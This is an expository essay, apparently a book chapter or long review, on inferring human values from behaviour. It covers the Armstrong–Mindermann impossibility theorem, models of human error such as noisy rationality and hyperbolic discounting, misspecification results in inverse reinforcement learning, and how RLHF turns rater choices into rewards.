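The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. So if we assume nothing about the planner, we cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour.

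Armstrong and Mindermann call three kinds of explanation degenerate, and the first three rows of the table are examples of them. In general form they are:

- an *indifferent* planner, which follows the policy whatever the reward is, paired with a reward of zero;
- a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else;
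- an *anti-greedy* planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that reward function.

The greedy pair looks sensible for a single choice between cake and salad, but much worse for a policy that covers a whole life, because the person then gets a reward for every train they miss and every sum they get wrong. The same method gave Block's vending machine its values.

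An AI that can't narrow down the reward function might at least try to act cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Let Reg(π, R) be the reward lost by following π instead of the best policy for R. Then for any policy π that the AI follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

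In other words, whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an assistant orders one of two meals for the cake eater. The worst mistake is to order a meal worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2. An assistant that chooses without randomising could lose the full 2. One that tosses a coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss. The bound concerns the worst case, so an AI with good reason to think some reward functions unlikely could expect to do better, but behaviour alone doesn't provide such a reason.

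The ambiguity is more troubling when the AI can influence the person. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a different button until the outsider flips it back. The agent may like the first button and be hijacked by the switch, like the second and be set free by it, or like whichever button the switch selects. Armstrong and Mindermann give the everyday example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They suggest that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in situations where they act badly by the standard of that function, but the AI can't apply this test until it has settled on the function.

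### Why simplicity doesn't remove the bad explanations

Other kinds of learning have similar "no free lunch" theorems, which mathematicians usually get around by assuming that simple explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this assumption is not enough to infer values from behaviour. They measure the complexity of a pair by K, the shortest-program length that Kosoy also uses.

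Start with any pair that fits the behaviour. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by adding "whatever the reward is, do this" and a reward of zero. Therefore

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c,

where c is the length of those instructions. Since this holds for the simplest pair too, the degenerate pairs are always within c bits of the minimum.

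Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to describe the chess player as someone who wants to win and looks three moves ahead. The greedy explanation is that the player wants to make the moves that such a person would make. It might take 5,100 bits. It still includes a description of winning, but only to specify which moves the player wants to make. An AI that adopted this longer explanation would help the player keep making the same mistakes.

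Under Sezener's weighting, however, a difference of 100 bits makes the greedy explanation 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the sensible one. So his method will avoid the degenerate pairs if the sensible pair is the simplest, which the inequality allows. Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that the pair we would call reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one, and they state this as a conjecture.

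Simplicity provably does little to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. If a planner and reward function (p, R) fit the policy, so do (−p, −R), where −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative. The chess player might want to win and be fairly good at it, or want to lose and be very bad at losing. In most programming languages, "choose the lowest" is as short as "choose the highest", so the two explanations differ by a few bits at most. An AI therefore can't rely on a preference for short programs to choose between them, and if it chose wrongly, it would work against everything the person wants.

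Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair can be slow, since the planner may have to run the whole policy again for each of 20 possible actions. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that if the planner may read the reward function's code, it can recognise a mere copy of the policy and run it only once. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, doesn't rule out a contrived explanation that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

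### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour takes a single character and every alternative takes millions of characters. The theorem therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as applying a planner to a reward, or reversing the signs of both, take short programs. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, though ordinary programming languages seem to qualify.

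In most uses of Occam's razor, this is a minor worry. For any two languages, there is a fixed limit on how much their measurements of length can differ, so enough data will eventually outweigh the choice of language. A physicist who starts with an awkward language gives too much weight to some bad theories, but those theories then make bad predictions. The rival explanations of the cake eater all make the same predictions, so the AI's conclusion depends on the language its designers chose, however long it watches.

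A language with short words for hunger, shame and temptation would probably favour sensible explanations of people. But its vocabulary would be a theory of human psychology, so the method would no longer be mind-general.

### Is the sensible explanation really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments for their conjecture. A sensible explanation has to specify how far each decision falls short of the best one, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods. Besides labelling this a bias, a full explanation would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent and greedy pairs need none of this information because they imply that nobody ever makes a mistake.

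But human behaviour is extremely complex, so any explanation of it will be too. The conjecture requires the sensible pair to contain more information than is needed to generate the behaviour. If something in the brain represents what people want, and other processes distort it, the shortest program for human behaviour might contain the sensible pair.

Their argument from disagreement addresses this better. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other researchers found that the order of questions could change how people assessed their own values. If judgements of what someone wants depend partly on who is judging, the person's behaviour alone can't determine them. A defender of simplicity could still say that some of the judges are wrong.

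The last argument is that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without success. This is weak evidence, since for most of history nobody had a good account of motion either. All three arguments make the conjecture plausible, but I think it's also possible that the shortest program for a human being doesn't divide into a planner and a reward. It might have dozens of interacting parts, and somebody would then have to decide which ones an AI should serve and which it should correct.

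### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, which favour some pairs over others that fit the same behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is slightly inexact, because what a person wants is arguably a fact about them. But an AI that treats R as its goal will also treat any departure from R as an error, and the record of behaviour doesn't show which actions were errors.

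A normative assumption can be general. Kosoy's measure of how agent-like a policy is, for example, combines simplicity with the assumption that agents are mostly good at getting what they want, so it would favour reading the cake eater as someone who wants cake. It gives the degenerate pairs scores of about zero or below. Other researchers assume particular human biases, such as impulsiveness, and test whether this improves the inference.

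Armstrong has proposed using regret, in the everyday sense. If the cake eater says after most meals that they wish they had ordered the salad, and we assume such statements are accurate, then salad has the higher reward and the cake was a mistake. The assumption fits how people often judge themselves. It would also help with the smoker, who may regret a cigarette without ever having refused one.

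Inferring values from regret raises several difficulties. People express regret out of politeness, or to impress a friend who is on a diet. Making an exception for each such context would make the assumption long and complicated, and the designers would need a theory of human manners to write the exceptions. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a "hyper-regret disorder" in which a person regrets every choice, so regret provides no information. In a common, milder version, someone may regret the cake on the way home and the salad at bedtime. An AI whose goal was the absence of regret might also find it easier to stop people feeling regret than to improve their choices.

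Even perfectly accurate regret doesn't reveal all of a person's values. Suppose a waiter brings cake or salad at random, and the person says they are pleased with the salad and sorry about the cake. We conclude that they want salad, but they may be rational and like to be honest, or irrational and always fail to hide their taste for salad as they want to. To exclude the second possibility, we would have to assume something about speech as well. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* extends the approach from regret to people's answers, emotions and narratives, and he later proposed a way to combine the conflicting preferences this evidence produces.

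### How people manage it

One objection is that people work out what others want all the time. Almost everyone would agree that a person who trips on a step didn't want to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to humans too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. This explains the agreement well, but it doesn't show that the judgments are accurate. People who shared a mistaken assumption about when desires are genuine would agree on the wrong answer. We also can't check the judgments by how well they predict behaviour, because the rival explanations predict it equally well.

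Our success at inferring one another's values shows that some workable set of assumptions exists and that a human brain can hold it. Those assumptions may still be hard to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the skill to other social abilities, which feel simple to us but are very difficult to program. An AI could try to learn the assumptions from what people say about one another, but its designers would first have to decide that those statements are evidence of values.

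### Looking inside the agent

The theorem is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether an AI could learn more by examining the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her, but her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think he is unlikely to have the four tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has them. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites in this hand.

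Her thought process would distinguish them. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while in the other she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. So two programs with the same output can differ in ways that seem to reveal the purpose of each.

But this works only if we know which part of the program stands for the chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann gave the variables in their two programs helpful names, but neurons have no such labels. We could look for parts that play the right role, for instance by requiring that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. This is Lewis's approach to mental states, and it could in principle apply to any mind. It also faces Block's dilemma, in which descriptions of these roles fit either too many things or only humans. Looking inside the agent gives the AI more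 evidence than behaviour does, but the AI still needs an assumption about what counts as wanting.

### The structure of values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that values constrain one another. He is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in their bedroom tonight, although he has never observed this person's behaviour towards scorpions. He infers it from more basic values, such as health. His proposal is that the value V of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

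V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over all other relevant outcomes x.

Say that a woman called Miriam gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine has no intrinsic value for her, so its value is

(0.05 × −100) − (0.20 × −100) = 15.

An AI that sees someone get vaccinated against flu can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then that she would value other ways of avoiding it. A utility function that only listed the value of each outcome would lose this connection. Keeping such connections is better than treating every preference as separate when predicting what people want in situations nobody has faced.

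De Font-Reaulx doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. He mainly addresses a different one, how to generalise from values that an AI has already learned correctly. His inferences from behaviour still assume that people act effectively on what they want. The formula is also symmetrical, because reversing the sign of every intrinsic value reverses the sign of every other value and keeps all the connections between them. A Miriam who wants flu and is hopeless at catching it has values just as well structured. The prediction about the cousin also depends on knowing that people value their health and that scorpions threaten it.

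De Font-Reaulx ends with an open question about someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it has little effect on their health. An AI could know all of this person's values and beliefs and still have to decide whether to help them smoke.

### Charity and humanity

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can see which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. But whether someone accepts a sentence depends on what it means and what they believe, just as a policy depends on a reward and a planner. If a speaker accepts a sentence in the rain, it may mean "it is raining", or it may mean "it is sunny" and the speaker is mistaken.

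Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, which tells an interpreter to treat others as mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this was unavoidable, because a creature whose words and actions made no sense on that basis wouldn't count as having beliefs at all. In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead, which tells the interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires that are connected to each other and to the world in much the way our own are.

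In Grandy's example, a guest named Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man Paul can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the party's only martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. If we chose the interpretation that made Paul's beliefs as true as possible, we would take him to mean the man in the garden. But we know how people form beliefs, so we conclude that he means the man in front of him and is wrong.

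Applied to values, the principle of charity is close to the assumption behind IRL that people are good at getting what they want. It is the natural choice for a theory meant to cover all minds, because an interpreter can apply it to non-human agents. Taken to its limit, however, it leads to the greedy pair, which implies that the cake eater has never made a mistake. To avoid that conclusion, an interpreter needs some idea of which mistakes are likely and which desires are too strange to attribute to anyone. The principle of humanity supplies both, because we know from our own experience that someone can want the salad and order the cake. But it can also mislead us about people who differ from us, such as someone who likes cake and has never felt guilty about it.

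## Adding a model of human error to the inference

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity relies on knowing how people go wrong. To give an AI the same knowledge, its designers have to express it as a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to observers who assume nothing about the planner. Once designers choose a planner, they can learn a good deal about the reward from behaviour, but they will draw wrong conclusions if they choose a bad one.

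### Noisy rationality

The most common choice is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. Its formula for the probability that a person takes action a is

P(a) = exp(β V(a)) / the sum of exp(β V(b)) over all available actions b,

where V(a) is the value of the action, including later rewards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to never making a mistake.

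Suppose lunch at a vegetarian cafe is worth 2 to someone and lunch at a doughnut shop is worth 1. With β = 1, they go to the cafe with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. With β = 5, the probability is 99.3%. An observer runs this calculation backwards to infer values from choices. If the person goes to the cafe on 73% of days, an observer who assumes β = 1 infers that the cafe is worth 1 more than the doughnut shop, and one who assumes β = 5 infers that it is worth only 0.2 more. Both infer that the person prefers the cafe, but they disagree about how strongly.

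The formula doesn't refer to human beings, and it assumes much less than perfect rationality. But it does assume that the more valuable option is more likely to be chosen in every situation, and that each mistake is independent of the last. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman called Alice who sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she does this on nine days out of ten, an observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 will conclude that doughnuts are worth about 2.2 more to her than the cafe. Watching her for another year would only make the observer more confident. The same thing happens with a smoker who wants to quit, another of the paper's examples.

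### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues replace part of the random error with *hyperbolic discounting*, a model from psychology in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, the cafe is worth 10, and k = 1. At home she is four minutes from the doughnut shop and five from the cafe, so the doughnut counts for 6/5 = 1.2 and the cafe for 10/6, or about 1.7. She heads for the cafe. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for its full 6 and the cafe, a minute further on, for 10/2 = 5, so she goes in.

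Alice is "naive" because she doesn't foresee this. A "sophisticated" agent called Beth has the same tastes but knows what would happen at the door, so she takes a longer route to avoid it. If the detour adds two minutes, the cafe is still worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her when she sets out, slightly more than the doughnut. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would have to attribute her detour to chance or a liking for walks.

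Evans and colleagues' program works out which of many possible agents best explain a given walk. The agents differ in how much they value each restaurant, how steeply they discount future rewards, how noisy their choices are, what they believe, and whether they foresee temptation. For someone who chose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, the program calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. When hyperbolic discounting was left out of the model, the program inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the cafe visit to noise.

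To test the program, Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) said that the walker preferred the cafe. This suggests that people don't simply equate what someone chooses most with what they value most, but such a narrow majority hardly confirms the program's answer. A test with 120 people gave clearer results. They had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate beliefs. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Without this background, people more often mentioned preferences or false beliefs, such as Beth heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know had closed.

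These experiments compare the program only with human judgement, and Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for future work. Their model also makes a normative assumption by treating the undiscounted values as Alice's preferences and the discounting as her error. This keeps her values stable by attributing her change of mind to the planner, though Alice might disagree with that description when she is holding a doughnut.

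### Learning the errors from data

Designers who build the wrong assumption about human bias into an AI can do more harm than those who assume no bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. An AI that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could do it again.

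Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids in search of reward. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, each with and without random noise. They modeled the planner with a neural network. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. They also assumed either that the AI knows the true rewards on some grids or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the second case, the network starts as a copy of an optimal planner and then adjusts.

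The table shows what share of the maximum reward an AI earned by pursuing the goals it had inferred. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids.

| Planner used for the inference | Reward, average over 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
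| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network trained on grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts from optimality and adjusts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| The same network without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning algorithm, near-optimality assumed | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, the networks that learned the demonstrator's errors did better than those that assumed a fixed model. Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because neural networks plan imprecisely. An exact algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward from an optimal demonstrator and did better than the learned planners with every noise-free demonstrator. Their pessimism seems overdone for noisy demonstrators, where an imprecise planner that adapts can do better than a precise one with the wrong assumption. With a noisily rational demonstrator,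 the exact algorithm recovered only 8.7% of the reward, while both learned planners recovered over 91%.

The network without a rational starting point predicted moves best and recovered rewards worst, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It could fit the behaviour with almost any goal. The exact algorithm predicted moves badly, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it recovered the optimal demonstrator's goal almost perfectly. So we can't choose between models of human error just by checking which one predicts people best.

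### Habits

Noisy rationality also doesn't account for people's tendency to repeat their choices. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe someone who walks to work by a route that isn't the shortest, four days in a row. Suppose there are two routes and noisy rationality gives the longer one a probability of 27% each morning. Four long walks in a row then have a probability of about 0.5%, but on the fifth morning the model still gives the longer route a probability of 27%, because it treats each morning's choice as independent of the others.

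Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead of single courses of action:

P(π) is proportional to exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy π can expect to earn. A person is likely to have a good policy but may have a mediocre one, and they keep the policy they have. Each observed action then shifts the probabilities towards policies that would have produced it, and by the fifth morning the model expects the longer route.

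They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, noisy rationality predicted the players' moves no better than chance. The new model learned about each player only during a single game of less than three minutes, but it did almost as well as a model trained to imitate a separate set of human players.

In these tests the model was given the goal of delivering soup. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the model to help with inferring unknown goals too, but they leave that to future work. They argue that if noisy rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't lead us to the right reward when the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues' exact algorithm is a counterexample, so this isn't true in general. An unknown goal also makes consistent behaviour harder to interpret. Someone who takes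 the longer route every morning may do so out of habit or because they like the park it goes through, and we would expect them to be consistent in either case.

### What a wrong model costs

With a good model of someone's errors, an observer can find it easier to infer what that person wants than what a rational person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a walker near a hole, with rewards of different sizes on either side. A rational walker keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from the walk which one they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But the observer can infer the optimist's preference only if they know that the walker is an optimist, and no model of a real person will be exactly right.

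Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward function. For any model and any record of behaviour in a task with continuous actions, they construct an imaginary person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward function the AI infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They make this person deviate from the model at precisely the actions in the record, which a real person would be unlikely to do.

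They also prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D measures how far the person's choices diverge on average from the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply those choices distinguish one reward from another. Halving D halves the bound. The result requires, roughly, that making an option more attractive never makes a person less likely to choose it. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, but many natural biases satisfy it.

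In experiments by Hong and colleagues, better models of people led to better inferences. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways because they didn't allow for gravity. The AI had to infer where they were trying to land. Its model started out assuming an expert pilot, and as the researchers made the model more like the real players, the error shrank. Small flaws in the model never caused very large errors in the inference. This is good evidence about inferring a single number, the position of the landing pad, but a person's values involve far more unknowns.

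*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each standard model can tolerate. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates none. If we only want the inferred reward to give us the best policy, noisy rationality tolerates any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action is the most likely one in every situation. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because at the door of the doughnut shop she is most likely to take the action that is worth less to her. If we want the correct ranking of all policies, noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong value of β, which changes the size of the inferred preferences but not their order.

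Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), has more pessimistic results. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that if an observer is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the environment, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. At that distance, the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one.

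The smoker's porch shows how a small mistake in the discount factor can matter. Suppose an observer assumes a factor of 0.9, so that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The observer then can't tell the smoker's true reward function from one that also gives 900 points for stepping onto the porch and takes away 1,000 for leaving it a step later. At a factor of 0.9, the 1,000-point penalty counts for 900 and cancels the bonus. But if the true factor is 0.89, the penalty counts for only 890, and each trip seems to be worth 10 points more than it is. Larger bonuses and penalties would make the error as large as we like. Estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so a mistake of 0.01 would be modest. Skalse and Abate prove their theorem for discounting at a constant rate and leave open whether hyperbolic discounting has the same problem.

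The two groups disagree partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between the numbers that define the two rewards. Skalse and Abate object that a reward of 0.001 for cake and one of −0.001 are very close on this measure, although they lead to opposite choices, while doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing any choice. Their own measure also has a drawback, because it treats someone who slightly prefers cake and someone who slightly prefers salad as opposites. These two people behave almost identically, and confusing them may do little harm if neither cares much.

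They also differ in which rewards they allow. Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on strange reward functions, like the huge bonuses on the porch, and they point out that ruling out such functions in advance might restore some guarantees. Hong and colleagues in effect did this by leaving only one number unknown. To do the same for a person's values, we would need to know what kinds of things people want before we watch them, and that knowledge would be a theory of human motivation.

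### A person who is still learning

Alice's mistakes never go away, but many do as people gain experience, as with the film viewer in the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Their results show how much an observer can learn under each assumption:

| Assumption about the person | The best option | The probability of each choice | The reward of every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
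| Choices settle into noisy rationality | Conjectured | Conjectured | Possible |

"Possible" means that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero over time. The answers are the same whether the person faces one repeated choice or moves between different situations.

The proof of impossibility needs only a viewer who watches thrillers every night. This viewer may like all genres equally, or may like thrillers and get nothing from the rest. Either way, no other choice would please them more, so their average loss is zero, and the observer cannot learn which is true by watching for more nights. If thrillers disappeared from the catalogue, a recommender would have no basis for choosing what to offer.

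A noisily rational viewer reveals more about their preferences, because they sometimes choose the other genres. If in the long run they watch thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%, an observer who knows that β = 1 can infer that they value thrillers ln(70/20), or about 1.25, more than comedies, and comedies ln(20/10), or about 0.69, more than westerns.

Anyone who knows the reward of every option also knows which is best, so the open question in the conjectured entries is whether stronger guarantees exist. Unlike the proven bound, the conjectured ones would not get worse when the person hardly ever picks some option.

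Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that noisy rationality doesn't capture the limits on human thinking. Both of their assumptions also require the person to improve with practice, which is reasonable for someone choosing films but not for someone who has smoked for twenty years and regretted it for ten.

### Models trained on human choices

With enough data, a model can find the patterns in human choice by itself. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. A model like this could replace noisy rationality as a description of what people do, but it doesn't separate what they want from the mistakes they make. Shah and colleagues' best predictor had the same limitation.

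General-purpose language models may not predict people's mistakes. Ryan Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, predicted that people would choose between gambles more rationally than people actually do. People also tend to assume too much rationality when they interpret one another's choices, so a model could agree closely with human judges and share their error.

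Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, found another case in which people misjudge each other. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing payoffs with a stranger, and in other rounds they predicted the stranger's choices. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions, using noisy rationality to link them to the choices. On average, people gave their own payoff about nine times the weight of the stranger's, and they disliked being ahead more than being behind. When predicting, they correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but they initially believed that people mind being behind more than being ahead. If this result is right, it weakens the case for testing value learning against human judgement, as Evans and colleagues did.

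The work also shows that the list of possible motives matters as much as the model of error. Someone who turns down a split of 4 for themselves and 1 for the stranger in favour of 3 each may be generous or may dislike inequality. If the utility function has no term for generosity, the fitted model attributes generosity to a dislike of inequality, and the estimate can look stable but be wrong. Stanley and colleagues used randomly drawn payoffs to separate the two motives. For example, someone who chooses 3 for themselves and 5 for the stranger over 3 each is more likely to be generous.

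An AI can also ask people questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies people who teach a robot to carry a mug of coffee. A teacher might keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. An observer who assumes that the teacher is equally careful about everything would infer that the teacher doesn't mind coffee near people. The paper instead gives each feature of the task its own β, and where β is zero, the demonstration gives no evidence of what the teacher wants about that feature.

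Their robot works out which features the teacher neglected and shows two movements that differ in those features. It tells the teacher what to look at and asks which movement is better. In simulation, starting from this diagnosis beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, both the diagnosis and the explanations improved the results. The robot must start with a list of features that might matter, so it can't discover a concern missing from that list.

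## Training chatbots on human ratings

Chatbot developers also ask people which of two outputs is better, and they collect the answers in large numbers. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good responses, and it has three steps:

1. People read a prompt and two responses to it, and pick the better response.
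2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give every response a score that predicts these choices.
3. The chatbot responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the original model, because it might otherwise give up grammatical sentences for a higher score.

To get from choices to scores, developers typically use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score r(A) and response B has the score r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

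P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

In the Bradley-Terry model, people pick A half the time if the two scores are equal, about 73% of the time if A's score is higher by 1, and about 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. The model is noisy rationality for a choice between two options, with β set to 1.

The formula makes all three assumptions about the raters. It assumes stability because each response has one score that doesn't change over time, so a rater who would choose differently next week is treated as making random errors. It assumes unity because it treats all the raters as one person. If 73 of 100 people want a short answer and 27 want a long one, the reward model learns a gap of about 1 between the two scores, the same as if each person picked the short answer 73% of the time. It assumes consistency because the scores are numbers. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and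 B over C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they pick A over C 88% of the time. If they instead prefer A over B, B over C and C over A, all equally strongly, the best fit gives all three the same score and treats each choice as a coin toss.

### The theory that nobody states

Developers seldom present any of this as a theory of values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the theories of values behind 94 papers on value alignment. Two readers answered a list of questions about each paper, choosing between two options or "not applicable". The table gives some of the results. Kappa is the readers' agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce.

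| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement on the question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| Maximises utility | 87% | 84.2% | 0.365 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.541 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.133 |

The readers agreed fairly well about preferences and utility. On whether a paper treats values as static, they gave the same answer only about half the time, so the 53% is a weak result. The wording of the question may have caused the disagreement. Values counted as static if they don't change, or if the paper doesn't explain how they change, so readers could mark a paper that never raises the subject as either "static" or "not applicable". Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the rates they list for 15 questions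 average about 70%.

How they chose papers also explains part of the survey's result. They started with four influential papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept some of the most cited ones that dealt seriously with values. Papers found this way were likely to use preferences, so the survey is better evidence about research around RLHF than about alignment research in general.

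Smart and colleagues argue that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to believing that values are individual, static and a matter of maximising utility. I think this goes too far, because engineers often use models they know to be false. The OpenAI researchers who applied RLHF to GPT-3 acknowledged in 2022 that they had aligned it with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, not with human values more broadly. But the training uses the ratings in the same way whatever its designers believe.

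In another paper from the sample, Jan Leike and colleagues claimed in 2018 that their approach doesn't depend on any particular ethical paradigm or on what the user prefers, as long as people can provide enough feedback, which would make it nearly a mind-general theory. But more feedback only helps if it reflects what people value, and whether it does is a question about human psychology.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

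Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a person's rating often doesn't reflect what they care about, drawing on sixty years of behavioural research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever seems relevant at the time. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971, for instance, that people may choose one gamble over another and still put a higher price on the one they turned down. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about what the person cares about.

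Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' responses in conversations. In the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 raters in the United States scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they are. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items, and counted an inconsistency whenever one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points.

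By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). For the median rater, the share was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

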